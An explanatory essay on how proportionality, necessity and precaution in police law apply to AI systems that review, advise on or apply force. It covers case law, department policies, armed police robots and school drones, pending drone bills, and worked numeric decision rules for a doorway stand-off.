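# Training and testing proportionality judgment in AI used for policing and crowd control

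## What proportionate force means in police law

Police law requires force to be proportionate, which means the harm it may cause must not be excessive for the threat officers face and the lawful aim they pursue. Force here means physical coercion, from a hand on the arm to a firearm. Judges apply the requirement after the event, police departments write it into their manuals, and officers have to meet it on the spot, often within seconds. An AI system that reviews an officer's force, recommends an option or applies force itself would need some version of the same judgment. Courts and governments developed several different versions of it for human officers.

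Suppose a man is standing in the doorway of his flat. A neighbour has called the police about shouting and said the man might have a knife. Two officers arrive and can see his left hand, but his right hand is behind the door frame. He does not answer when they tell him to show it.

The officers first need a lawful aim for using force, such as protecting anyone else in the flat or making an arrest for which they have grounds. The man's rudeness alone does not give them one. The force must also be necessary, meaning that no less harmful option would achieve that aim. If the officers could protect everyone just as well by stepping back and continuing to talk, firing a Taser (a weapon that disables people with an electric current) is unnecessary, however alarming the man looks.

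The proportionality test compares the harm of the officers' chosen option with what is at stake, whereas the necessity test compares their options with each other. Suppose a man wanted for an unpaid fine runs from the police, and only shooting him would stop him. Shooting is then the least harmful option that would work, but the harm is still far out of proportion to the unpaid fine.

Precaution is the duty to plan and act beforehand so that force is not needed, or does less harm. In the doorway example, it covers whether the call handler told officers the person "might have a knife" or "has a knife", whether the officers brought a shield, and whether they stopped two metres from the door or six.

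### The international rules

Many of the international rules on police force first appeared in a 1979 code of conduct and the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990). Neither is a treaty, but lawyers widely regard many of their key rules as binding international law, according to the Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life*.

Necessity comes first in the Basic Principles. Officers must try non-violent means as far as possible, and may use force only if other means have failed or hold no promise of working. Any force they use must be proportionate to both the seriousness of the offence and the lawful objective. The man in the doorway may have committed no offence, perhaps because he is in a mental health crisis, and then only the objective of protecting someone could justify force.

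For firearms, the United Nations text sets a threshold rather than leaving officers to weigh harm against purpose. Officers may fire at a person only to counter an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to arrest or stop the escape of someone who presents such a danger, and only when less extreme means are insufficient. Intentional killing is lawful only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. No amount of disobedience or property damage is enough to permit firing. Officers must also identify themselves and give a warning, with time for the person to heed it, unless the warning would put people at risk or plainly be pointless.

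Throughout the document, precaution takes the form of duties on governments. They should train police in negotiation and persuasion and equip them with a broad range of means, including shields and helmets that reduce the need for any weapon. This range makes graduated force possible, meaning force chosen from options ordered by how much harm they can do. It also creates a need for rules about each option. The United Nations' *Guidance on less-lethal weapons in law enforcement* (2020) addresses that need for weapons meant to subdue with a lower risk of death than a firearm, such as tear gas or rubber bullets. It begins with general principles on force and then covers each weapon in turn, using scenarios.

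In Europe, the governing text is Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows a death only when it results from force "no more than absolutely necessary" to defend someone from unlawful violence, make a lawful arrest, prevent an escape, or quell a riot or insurrection. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights read "absolutely necessary" as a stricter test than the one it ordinarily applies when a state limits other rights, and held that the force must also be strictly proportionate to its purpose.

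The case arose in Gibraltar in March 1988, when British special forces soldiers shot dead three members of the IRA, the Irish paramilitary group. Superiors had told the soldiers that a car bomb was in place, that any of the three could set it off with a button on a hidden transmitter, and that they would probably do so if challenged. The suspects suddenly moved their hands, and the soldiers fired until they were sure that nobody could press a button. None of the three had a weapon or a detonator, and the car held no bomb. They had been planning an attack, though, and their explosives later turned up in Spain.

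The European Court of Human Rights assessed the soldiers' actions separately from the operation as a whole. An honest belief, held for good reasons, can justify force even if it proves mistaken, so the soldiers' own actions did not breach Article 2. The operation did, because the authorities had let the suspects cross the border, had made too little allowance for errors in the intelligence, and had relied on soldiers trained to keep shooting until the target was dead. One detail in the judgment bears directly on automated systems. A bomb-disposal soldier had looked the car over from outside, noticed an aerial out of place and reported a suspect car bomb, meaning little more than that he could not rule one out. By the time his assessment reached the soldiers who fired, the bomb was described as definite. The judges found that passing on such hypotheses as certainties made lethal force almost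 unavoidable.

That is the neighbour's "might have a knife" on a larger scale. Under this reading of precaution, whether force is lawful depends partly on how uncertain information reaches the person holding the weapon, and software that sends alerts to officers would be one of the ways it reaches them.

The judgment was also very close, with a vote of ten to nine (Tan, 1995, *Killing of IRA suspects breached right to life*). The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined cases before the court did, had found no breach by eleven votes to six. Both bodies relied on the same findings of fact, which neither side contested, but they disagreed about what "absolutely necessary" required in this case.

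### The American test

American constitutional law covers all of this with a single standard, reasonableness. The Fourth Amendment forbids "unreasonable" seizures, and using force to stop or arrest someone counts as a seizure.

U.S. law has a fairly definite rule on deadly force against a fleeing person. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the Supreme Court struck down a state law to the extent that it let officers shoot an apparently unarmed and harmless suspect to stop an escape. Justice White, writing for the Court, set two conditions. The force must be necessary to prevent the escape, and the officer must have probable cause, meaning good factual grounds, to believe there is a significant danger that the suspect will kill or seriously injure someone. The first condition is a necessity test, and the second is close to a proportionality test.

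They are harder to find in the general test, which comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Graham v. Connor* (1989). Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, felt an insulin reaction starting and hurried into a shop for orange juice, but he saw the queue and hurried out. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was riding in. Other officers arrived, handcuffed him, shoved his face against the car's hood and refused to let him have the juice a friend had brought. Graham had done nothing wrong in the shop, but he was left with a broken foot and other injuries.

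The lower courts had asked, among other things, whether the officers acted maliciously, a question the Supreme Court rejected. Under its objective reasonableness test, an officer's good or bad intentions are irrelevant, and judges must take the view of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight and with allowance for split-second decisions. They weigh the intrusion on the person against the government's interests, looking in particular at how serious the suspected crime is, whether the person poses an immediate threat, and whether he is resisting or fleeing. These factors do not include whether a gentler option would have worked. The lower courts' test had also considered the relation between the need for force and the amount used, which is close to proportionality, but the Supreme Court dropped that factor along with the inquiry into malice.

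In Graham v. Connor, the U.S. Supreme Court warned that reasonableness is "not capable of precise definition or mechanical application". It sent the case back without deciding whether the force against Graham was excessive, so the leading case on the subject lists considerations but doesn't show how to apply them to the facts.

FLETC, the US government's training organisation for federal officers, teaches the test as whether a reasonable officer *could* believe that the force was reasonable. Two officers at the doorway might therefore do quite different things and both pass. Because the test sets only the limit of acceptable force, an AI system trained on court outcomes would at best learn where that limit lies, and would learn much less about which of the permitted options does the least harm.

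Police shootings are sometimes found unreasonable. In May 2024 a sheriff's deputy in Florida shot Roger Fortson, a US airman, three seconds after Fortson opened his front door with a legally owned gun at his side. The sheriff's office found the shooting "not objectively reasonable" and dismissed the deputy within the month. Prosecutors later charged the deputy with manslaughter. Sutton and Dahir (2025), in *Police Use of Force Policies Across America*, describe the case and add that such findings are rare.

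### How far back to look

American courts disagreed for years about whether to consider the events leading up to the moment of threat when judging force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene. The U.S. Supreme Court settled much of the dispute in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025).

Roberto Felix stopped Ashtian Barnes on a highway outside Houston in 2016 over unpaid tolls. After they had talked for less than two minutes, Felix told him to get out of the car. Barnes restarted the engine instead. As the car began to move, Felix jumped onto its doorsill and fired twice into the interior, which he could not see. He fired the first shot two seconds after he jumped, and Barnes died at the scene.

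The trial court and the federal appeals court for the region, the Fifth Circuit, looked only at those two seconds. Under the Fifth Circuit's "moment-of-threat" rule, nothing earlier was relevant, and an officer clinging to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life. The Second, Fourth and Eighth Circuits also followed the rule, according to *Supreme Court Unanimously Rejects Fifth Circuit’s “Moment of the Threat” Doctrine*, a note from Weil, a law firm that filed a brief supporting Barnes's mother. Judge Higginbotham, who wrote the appeals court's opinion upholding the shooting, also wrote a separate opinion criticising the rule, in which he said he would have found the shooting unreasonable if he could have considered the whole encounter.

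The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the rule. Justice Kagan wrote that the inquiry "has no time limit". The final moment will often matter most, but earlier events can show why a reasonable officer would see an ambiguous movement as threatening or innocent. Considering a longer period can therefore help either side. In Kagan's own example, it helped the police. The Court had approved the shooting of a driver in an earlier case, even though his car had almost stopped, because he had just spent five minutes fleeing recklessly, at times at over 100 miles per hour, and was still trying to get away.

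In a concurring opinion, Justice Kavanaugh and three colleagues described an officer's options when a driver pulls away. He can let the car go, chase it, shoot at the tyres or try to stop it by grabbing on, and each option may get somebody killed. This is in effect an argument about necessity, and it depends heavily on predicting what would have happened if the officer had chosen another option.

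The justices declined to say whether, or how, an officer's own part in creating the danger affects the result, so they did not decide how Felix's jump should count. In the doorway example, an officer steps within arm's reach, the man's hidden hand comes up, and the officer shoots. The European court can count the decision to step forward against the state, as part of how the police controlled the operation. An American court must now consider the step as context, but the Supreme Court has not said whether a bad decision to step forward can make the shot unlawful.

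The period that the law considers determines what an AI system needs as input. Two seconds of footage from an officer's body camera might show a man raising his hand, while two minutes might show that he was pointing to his ear to signal that he is deaf. American courts also judge the facts as the officer knew them at the time, so a reviewing system needs the radio messages the officer heard and has to disregard what emerged only later, such as that a suspected weapon was a phone. Under *McCann*, the relevant record also includes briefings and deployment decisions that no body camera would have captured. A system given only the clip could apply the moment-of-threat rule quite well, but that rule is no longer the law.

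### What police departments add

Constitutional tests set a minimum standard for police use of force. About 18,000 American police agencies largely write their own rules above that minimum, and an officer can be fired for breaking a department rule without having broken the law. Under the policy in Arlington, Texas, a breach of policy alone leads only to discipline within the department.

Sutton and Dahir, working at Stanford's Center for Racial Justice, collected the force policies of the 100 largest US cities through 2023. Their team read 11,634 pages and answered 22 yes-or-no questions about each policy, which gives 2,200 data points. Some of the results:

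| Provision | Policies out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Officers must intervene against a colleague's excessive force or misconduct | 93 |
| Officers must provide medical aid after using force | 93 |
| No shooting at fleeing people unless they pose an imminent threat of death or serious injury | 93 |
| No chokeholds, unless deadly force is authorised | 92 |
| Officers must try to calm the situation before using force | 79 |
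| Deadly force only as a last resort | 54 |
| Force must be necessary and proportionate, beyond "objectively reasonable" | 48 |
| No pepper spray against detained or passively resisting people | 41 |
| Drawing a firearm only where deadly force is authorised | 27 |
| No blows to the head, neck or spine, unless deadly force is authorised | 18 |

(For the duty to intervene, the study's summary gives 95 and its results section 93.)

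Departments agree on a handful of specific prohibitions and duties, several of which spread quickly after a Minneapolis officer killed George Floyd in 2020. They are almost evenly split on the basic standard. They also disagree on some specific acts, including when an officer may draw a gun, which would matter immediately at the doorway. In about a quarter of these cities, an officer may not draw a gun until deadly force would be justified. In Chesapeake, Virginia, an officer may draw on a reasonable belief that the weapon may become necessary, and the policy lists building searches as an example.

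I would not lean hard on the figure of 48, since it covers quite different texts.

Oakland requires force to be reasonable, necessary and proportional. Tampa authorises "only the minimum level of force necessary to control the situation", and an officer could follow that rule while doing harm far out of proportion to the value of control. Stanford Law School's *Stanford Center for Racial Justice Brings Transparency to the Rules*, which announced a study of departments' written policies, notes wide variation in how clearly departments define necessity, proportionality and last resort. The study does not cover what officers do in practice, and it leaves out the more than 10,000 departments with fewer than 30 officers.

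The rules also change over time. Among 89 of these departments with earlier data, 22% restricted chokeholds in 2015–2016. Nashville has changed its standard from "reasonably necessary" to "necessary" force and added a proportionality rule. A file that a supervisor closed as "within policy" in 2015 may describe conduct that the same department now forbids, which complicates training a system on old files.

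### Which standard a system serves

Suppose the officer at the doorway shoots, and the man turns out to have been holding a television remote. If an AI system reviews the case, a verdict of "justified" could mean that a reasonable officer could have believed the man was about to attack, which may be enough under *Graham*. It could mean that the shooting was absolutely necessary, in which case the review should also have examined how "might have a knife" became "has a knife" on the radio. Or it could mean that the officer followed a city policy that allows deadly force only as a last resort, in which case it matters whether he could have backed down the stairs. These standards can lead to different verdicts on the same facts, so whoever commissions the system has to specify which one it should apply and supply the records needed to apply it.

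Whichever standard is chosen, people must still use judgment to apply it in hard cases. "Immediate", "reasonable" and "absolutely necessary" are what lawyers call open-textured terms, meaning that their wording does not decide every case. Nineteen judges working from an agreed set of facts split ten to nine over one of them. A developer who instructs a system to "use only proportionate force" leaves the system to make the same kind of judgment.

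## Machines that review, recommend or apply force

Software could review the officers' use of force after the doorway encounter, advise them during it, or control a weapon itself. A shot can't be undone, unlike a mistaken review, which an investigator can correct months later.

| Role | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing | Body-worn video (footage from a camera on an officer's uniform), radio recordings, reports, department rules | A finding or warning flag, such as "excessive" | A supervisor, investigator or court | Companies sell AI that drafts reports. There is little public evidence of software deciding whether force was excessive. |
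| Advising | Live video, sensor readings, details of the call | An alert or a suggested option | The officer or guard | Weapon alerts are in use. Advice on how much force to use is still mostly an idea. |
| Applying | Live video, maps, the machine's position | Noise, irritant, impact or an explosion | A remote operator, or the software itself | Police occasionally use remote-controlled machines, and schools are piloting them. No American case described below involves a machine deciding to use force. |

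The reviewing software now on sale does not judge whether force was proportionate. Covering Companies' *Axon trades Tasers for tech in software and AI push* (2025) reports that Axon, which makes the Taser, has added AI-generated police reports to its body cameras and evidence storage. The wording of such a report may still influence whoever judges the force it describes.

Weapon alerts are a simple form of advice. The Evolv Express scanner checks people as they walk between two upright sensors and draws an orange box on a screen where it detects a weapon. *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) reports that some safety consultants warn schools against buying AI weapon detectors because of their cost. A guard who sees the box still has to decide what to do. Unless the screen also shows how likely the alert is to be correct, it presents a possibility as a fact, which is the fault the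 European judges found in *McCann*. A system that recommended stepping back or firing a Taser would have to compare the options and weigh their harm, which the scanner does not do.

### Who decides when a machine applies force

People often call any armed police machine a robot, whoever controls it. Under remote control, a person watches through a camera and decides when to use the weapon, so a human still judges proportionality. A machine decision is one in which software selects the target, when to use force or what kind of force to use. A machine can steer itself down a corridor without making such a decision.

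In 2016, Dallas police became the first in the United States to kill a suspect with a robot, during a standoff with a sniper who had killed five officers and injured nine other people. They used a wheeled bomb-squad robot rigged with explosives, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group. Officers controlled the robot remotely and made the decision to kill. A grand jury later found that decision justified. The threat was grave enough for lethal force, so any doubt would be about whether it was necessary or officers could safely have waited. An explosive charge also doesn't let officers increase force in steps once the robot is in place.

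Police have used other remote-controlled robots in less harmful ways. Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots* describes one in Los Angeles County that used its claw to take a gun from a suspect, also in 2016. In Lubbock, Texas, in 2024, a robot sprayed tear gas into a room where a suspect had barricaded himself. When he ran out, its operators drove it onto him and pinned him down. A review of the robot that covered only its tear gas would have missed this second use of force.

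Governing also raises a problem for the usual justification for police use of force. Officers may use force to protect themselves, but a robot has no life to protect. If the two officers at the doorway sent in a robot and waited downstairs, the man's hidden hand would mainly threaten the robot. Unless someone else in the flat were in danger, much of the case for shooting him would be gone.

In late November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use remote-controlled robots armed with explosives when lives were at stake and no alternative was available, according to Har and Lauer (2022) in *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'*. A new California law had prompted the vote by requiring police to list their military-grade equipment and seek public approval for its use. The supervisors' rule set a threat threshold and a necessity test, and left humans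 to apply both. After a public backlash, the supervisors soon reversed their decision and banned robots from using lethal force.

There is little evidence on crowd-control machines outside the United States. A photograph published with Har and Lauer's article shows a paintball-firing robot that Israeli riot police displayed at a 2010 exhibition. According to Privacy SOS, a privacy campaign site, a South African company promoted a drone armed with plastic munitions to mining companies facing strikes. Neither source describes how autonomous the machine is or reports its use on a crowd.

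### Drones against school shooters

In May 2022 a gunman attacked Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. Less than ten days later, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company had begun developing a drone armed with a Taser (The Markup, *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023). In Smith's concept video, drones sit in school ceilings inside cases that resemble smoke detectors. When a teacher presses a panic button, a trained pilot flies the drone remotely (Fortune, 2022).

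Axon's plan also called for remote control. The trade publication Government Fleet reported Axon's promise that an "authenticated and authorized human operator" would make every decision to use force and accept legal and moral responsibility for it. Despite this promise, nine of the 13 members of Axon's own AI ethics board resigned over the plan. Smith said in a statement carried by Government Fleet that Axon was pausing it. Axon later bought a military drone maker.

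Campus Guardian Angel, a company in Austin, Texas, uses a similar idea in schools. At Deltona High School in Florida, it has placed 13 boxes of three drones each in busy areas such as the cafeteria and gym, according to WTXL's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus*. When staff press an emergency button, pilots in Austin, more than 1,000 miles away, take control of the drones and aim to reach the attacker within 15 seconds. They can distract him with lights and sirens, use pepper spray or pepper balls, or ram him with a drone at high speed.

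These options form a short scale of graduated force, and a human chooses the level. The pilots work for a private company, and some came from competitive drone racing. Other members of the response team are former SWAT officers and emergency dispatchers. Neither Blad nor WTXL describes the rule for choosing between a siren and a collision, or for holding back when a pupil is in the way.

The launch has run late. The Florida Department of Education's *Guardian Angel Drone Pilot Program Launches in Three Florida School Districts* (2025) announced the programme that November, and The Texas Tribune later reported that the company expected to go live by the end of March. Installation was still under way in August. By 14 October 2026, Roebuck's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (2026) described pilots as able to deploy the Deltona drones, so the programme appears to have begun there.

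Progress at the other schools is less clear. In July, ABC11's *Some schools installing pepper-spraying drones to help stop active school shooters* (2026) reported that at least nine schools were receiving the equipment. In early August, the company said it was already protecting schools in three states, according to WBAP's *Austin Company Deploys School Safety Drones In Three States* (2026). Later that month, Martin (2026), in *3 states are testing out drones*, still described schools in Georgia, Florida and Colorado as planning to deploy the drones. Blad wrote in May that the drones had never been used in a real school shooting, and none of the later reports describes such a use.

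A remote drone pilot receives video and maps and sends back steering and weapon commands. Software could in principle handle the same signals, so letting it make the decisions instead of the pilot might not require a new aircraft. Axon explicitly ruled out that step for its Taser drone, and Campus Guardian Angel advertises the skill of its human pilots.

### What American law allows

Section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 makes it illegal to fly a drone with a dangerous weapon attached, unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has specifically authorised the flight. Each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $25,000. The FAA's *Drones and Weapons, A Dangerous Mix* defines a dangerous weapon as any item used for, or "readily capable of", causing death or serious bodily injury. The agency's examples include guns, bombs and flamethrowers, but it is less obvious whether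 pepper gel carried by a drone would count.

Two bills in Congress could eventually allow police to use armed drones against active shooters. Representative Troy Nehls introduced the *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2025* (H.R. 3598) in May 2025, and Senator Jim Justice introduced the *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2026* (S. 4309) in April 2026. Their operative provisions are the same. Both reaffirm section 363 and would give the FAA two months to set up a pilot programme examining weapons, training, safety procedures and how well the drones work indoors. After reporting to Congress, the agency would begin writing rules for approving police use.

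The bills limit that use to an "active shooter event", in which someone is killing or trying to kill people with a firearm or explosives, the response involves a significant risk to life, and the person will remain a threat unless someone uses force immediately. This definition is narrower than the summary from the sponsor, Senator Jim Justice, whose office gives a hostage event as another example. A hostage-taker who has not tried to kill anyone seems to fall outside the definition.

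The definition of a nonlethal weapon is looser. It covers devices designed and mainly used to incapacitate people while minimising deaths and permanent injuries, with effects "intended" to be reversible. Section 363 is based on what a weapon can do, while the bills' definition is based largely on what its designers meant it to do. The bills expressly allow a weapon to meet both definitions. An AI system therefore could not rely on the legal label "nonlethal" to estimate a weapon's likely harm.

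Neither bill requires a human to make each decision to fire. Both call for operator training and procedures and permit "targeting sensors" as extra equipment, but they set no limit on what software may decide. They require law enforcement to operate the drones. Manufacturers could get approval only for testing, validation and demonstrations, so the proposed approval route does not seem to cover a private company's pilots responding to a school shooting.

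Both bills were still in committee on 5 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. I found no later action on either. They will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

State laws on armed drones vary. In 2017, Nevada, North Carolina, Oregon, Vermont and Wisconsin banned weaponised drones for everyone, while Maine and Virginia barred only police from using them, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count reported by DroneLife (2017). North Dakota allowed police drones to carry less-lethal weapons, including stun guns, rubber bullets and tear gas (Law Officer, *Bill would allow police to use weaponized drones*). Some of these laws may have changed since.

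More recent attempts at bans have had mixed results. A Massachusetts bill failed even though Boston Dynamics, which makes robotic dogs for police departments, campaigned for it alongside the state's ACLU. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a similar bill in California, arguing that police sometimes need remotely operated robots for less-lethal force. In New York, one bill would ban weaponised police robots and unarmed ones that might injure someone. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* covered another bill, which exempted the police.

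### The dispute over less-lethal drones

Justice argues that the drones would keep officers out of the line of fire and spare them from having to use deadly force. His office adds that captives, bystanders and even the suspect would be safer. This is an argument from necessity, since officers no longer need to shoot a gunman if a drone can stop him without killing him.

*Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* (Guariglia, 2026) explains why the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, doubts that the drones would work. Demonstrations show drones hitting stationary mannequins in controlled conditions, which is poor evidence that they could hit a moving gunman in a crowded corridor. A drone could also hurt bystanders or people trying to help. The gunman might fire at the drone and hit pupils fleeing behind it, and EFF says it is unclear whether the pilots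 could see those pupils.

Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant whom Blad interviewed, points out that the gunman may be hard to locate because attackers move quickly and several teachers may press their alert buttons at once. The drones also cannot fly through closed doors, although they carry lances that can break some windows. Justin Marston, the company's chief executive, replies that police typically take minutes to arrive, and compares the drones to sprinklers, which schools install alongside other fire precautions. The comparison assumes that the drones work, which nobody has yet shown in a real attack.

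EFF wants governments to stop buying armed machines and to ban all force by drones and robots, including less-lethal force, so San Francisco's ban on deadly force would not be enough. It also worries that police could easily arm the drones they already have. Techdirt's *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (2026) reports that hundreds of police departments have met a requirement for sending drones to emergency calls. Skydio, a major supplier, has backed away from the idea of stopping customers from arming its drones, though its chief executive was answering a question about the military.

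Many places have no specific rule on armed police drones and robots. Guariglia's claim in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (30 November 2026) that no laws protect Americans from them is too sweeping, given section 363 and the state bans. The Policing Project at New York University takes a less absolute position than EFF. It supports a moratorium on robots using force until there is much more research, but does not rule out that such force might someday be appropriate.

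An active shooting is also a fairly easy case for proportionality, because the threat is grave enough to justify almost any less-lethal force against the attacker. The judgment is much harder if police send the same drone to a barricaded suspect, as in Lubbock, or to a man who will not show his right hand. EFF has warned since the San Francisco debate that police equipment tends to spread from extreme emergencies to "everyday or casual" use.

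## Writing proportionality as a decision rule

A police manual can tell officers to use proportionate force and leave the rest to their judgment, but for software, someone has to decide which facts count and how to combine them. American police departments have written rules of this kind for officers since the 1980s. The simplest rules match force to resistance, meaning anything a person does to avoid police control, from ignoring an order to attacking. More elaborate rules compare the harm each option would cause with the harm it would prevent.

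### Matching force to resistance

A force continuum is in effect a lookup table that matches levels of resistance to levels of force. In one common arrangement, officers may take hold of a person who ignores orders, use pepper spray or a Taser on someone who pulls away, and shoot someone who attacks with a deadly weapon. They can start at whichever level fits the resistance and don't have to try lower levels first.

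Programming such a table would be easy, but departments disagree about what belongs in it. The National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research arm of the US Justice Department, funded a national survey of force policies. NIJ's *Assessing Police Use-of-Force Policy and Outcomes* (2016) reports that 80% of agencies used a continuum. They ranked the types of force in 123 ways, with three to nine levels, and had most trouble placing chemical sprays and Tasers. The survey's technical report, *Assessing Police Use of Force Policy*, classifies 73% of the continuum policies as linear, while others use grids or wheels. In *Examining Less Lethal Force Policy And The Force Continuum*, Terrill and Paoline (2013) concluded that practitioners have no commonly accepted continuum. The research grant dates from 2005, so present policies may differ. But old case files still follow the old tables, and a system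 trained on files from several departments would learn from tables that contradict each other.

A more serious fault is that the table ranks people by resistance, which is different from danger. *Re-examining the Use of Force Continuum* (McLean, Alikhan and Alpert, 2023) points out that some continua allow pepper spray against anyone who is actively resisting, or even fleeing. Officers who spray retreating protesters may therefore be complying with policy. The table can also understate danger. In the doorway example, a man who ignores an order to show his hand is only passively resisting, which puts him near the bottom of the table even if the hand holds a knife.

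McLean and colleagues would have officers assess the threat instead, and use force only against someone who has the ability, opportunity and intent to harm somebody. That rule would allow force in the knife case but not against the retreating protesters. Taken literally, it would also stop officers from carrying a peaceful protester off a road, since lifting someone is also force.

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) rejects the force continuum as a reading of proportionality. Its teaching notes, *The general principles of use of force in law enforcement*, describe proportionality as a ceiling on lawful force. It does not require police to raise force in stages or to answer violence in kind.

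### Subtracting resistance from force

The criminologists Geoffrey Alpert and Roger Dunham turned the lookup table into a number. Their force factor scores an officer's force and the person's resistance on matching scales from 1 to 4, then subtracts one from the other:

force factor = level of force − level of resistance

An officer who wrestles down (force level 3) a person who is only passively resisting (resistance level 2) scores +1, the difference between the two levels. Alpert and Dunham applied the measure to police records from two Oregon cities and Miami-Dade County, Florida. Scores clustered around zero, slightly above it in Oregon and slightly below it in Miami-Dade.

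A computer could calculate the force factor for thousands of files, and a department could use it to find units whose officers regularly use force that exceeds the resistance they meet. People can also score it fairly consistently. In *Reliability of the Force Factor Method in Police Use-of-Force Research*, two teams separately coded 1,240 Seattle police reports and reached acceptable agreement. They scored encounters move by move, for up to ten rounds, which preserves the sequence of events that a single score for the worst moment would lose. But both teams worked from the police department's own written accounts, so their agreement is not evidence that the accounts were accurate.

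The subtraction doesn't work as a test of proportionality. In both places, the top level of force covered subduing someone by any means other than hands, including a baton or a gun. If a man attacks an officer (4), pepper spray (4) and a bullet (4) both score zero. In the Miami-Dade cases where the suspect was injured, the average score was slightly negative, so a low score doesn't mean nobody got hurt. Alpert and Dunham warned against treating a positive score as proof of excessive force, since an officer may need to use more force than the other person to gain control.

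The score also leaves out what else the officers could have done, and what would have happened if they had done nothing.

### Comparing harms

Seth Lazar's *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012) begins with the usual definition, on which force is necessary if nothing less harmful would avert the threat. Lazar then imagines a defender who can disarm an attacker, breaking her rib, with a 50% chance of saving his own life, or shoot her dead, with a 90% chance. If a less harmful option only needs some chance of working, he must try to disarm her, even if his chance of success were 10%. If instead he may choose the most effective proportionate option, and must choose the less harmful one only when options are equally effective, he may kill her even if disarming her would work 85% of the time.

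Lazar concludes that the defender has to compare his options in pairs, looking at harm inflicted and harm averted together. For police, a simplified version of that test would go as follows. Compare each option with the next less harmful one, and allow it only if

extra harm averted ≥ k × extra harm imposed

Harm imposed is the harm police do to the person and to bystanders. Harm averted is the reduction in the harm the threat would otherwise do. The multiplier k is the number of units of harm officers must avert to justify imposing one. Lazar gives no such number and leaves the trade-off to judgment, but a computer needs something to replace that judgment.

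Both quantities are expected harms, the severity of each possible injury multiplied by its probability. Lazar calculates the probabilities from the evidence available to a reasonable person in the defender's position. If the defender had no way of knowing that a button under his desk would have raised an impenetrable screen, shooting the attacker could still have been necessary. American and European courts likewise allow for honest, reasonable mistakes. A thermal camera provides a machine with more evidence than the officer beside it has, so the machine should arguably meet a stricter test.

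The formula tests proportionality when it compares an action with doing nothing, and necessity when it compares the action with another option. Thomas Hurka, writing about war in *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008), calls the necessity conditions "comparative versions" of the proportionality conditions.

### The doorway in numbers

Let p be the probability that the man in the doorway is about to make a serious attack, and suppose for now that the officers know it. The numbers in this example are invented. An attack would do 20 units of harm if the officers had stayed where they are and kept talking, 8 if they had fired a Taser, and 10 if they had moved back behind a barrier, such as a shield. The Taser also does 2 units of harm to the man, whether or not he meant to attack. Moving behind the barrier does him 0.2 units of harm, from the strain of a longer stand-off.

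Expected harm is therefore 20p for talking, 8p + 2 for the Taser and 10p + 0.2 for the barrier.

| Comparison (invented numbers) | Extra harm averted | Extra harm imposed | Allowed if k = 1 | Allowed if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier instead of talking | 10p | 0.2 | p of 0.02 or more | p of 0.04 or more |
| Taser instead of talking | 12p | 2 | p of 0.17 or more | p of 0.33 or more |
| Taser instead of barrier | 2p | 1.8 | p of 0.9 or more | Never |

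When p = 0.5 and k = 1, officers who consider only talking or firing would fire the Taser, because it averts 6 units of harm and imposes 2. If they also consider the barrier, the Taser fails the test, because it averts only 1 unit more than the barrier and imposes 1.8 more. In legal terms, the Taser is proportionate but unnecessary. With k still at 1, whether they fire at any p between 0.17 and 0.9 depends on whether they consider the barrier. At k = 2, the Taser would have to avert 3.6 units more than the barrier, but it averts only 2 more even if an attack is certain.

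The list of options therefore needs as much checking as the estimate of threat. Careless wording can remove an option. In *Why We Need To Challenge Conventional Thinking On Police Use of Force* (2016), the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), an American research and policy organisation for police leaders, tells officers to ask whether a less injurious option would achieve the same objective "as effectively and safely". Read strictly, this question would let the officers ignore the barrier, since an attack does slightly more harm with officers behind it than after a Taser shot.

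The list can also be too long. Suppose somebody adds tear gas, which at p = 0.5 imposes 1.9 units of harm and leaves 5.5 units of expected harm from an attack. The gas is worse than the barrier on both counts. But the Taser averts 1.5 units more than the gas and imposes only 0.1 more, so adding a bad option makes the Taser look good. To prevent this, the system must remove each option that fails before it compares the next one.

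Even a correct calculation only sets an upper limit on force, as UNODC's reading of proportionality does. Talking always passes this test because it imposes no harm, even when an attack is nearly certain and someone else is in the flat. A system that recommends an option therefore needs a further instruction, such as choosing the permitted option with the lowest expected harm overall.

Earlier decisions also change the list of options. In April 2014 a Milwaukee officer found Dontre Hamilton, who was mentally ill, lying in a park. Two other officers had already dealt with him peacefully and left. This officer got Hamilton to his feet and began patting him down for weapons. They fought, Hamilton got hold of the officer's baton and hit him with it, and the officer shot him dead. Milwaukee's police chief, Ed Flynn, told PERF that by then the officer had no options left, and fired him for the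 decisions that had put him there. A system that applied the comparison rule only to the shot would not check the officer's earlier decisions, made when he could still have left Hamilton alone.

The usual continuum of force omits some useful options. For a traffic stop that turns tense without endangering anyone, Cathy Lanier, then police chief in Washington, D.C., recommended stepping back, getting a warrant and making the arrest later. The officer can wait because they already have the driver's details.

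### Do more options reduce force?

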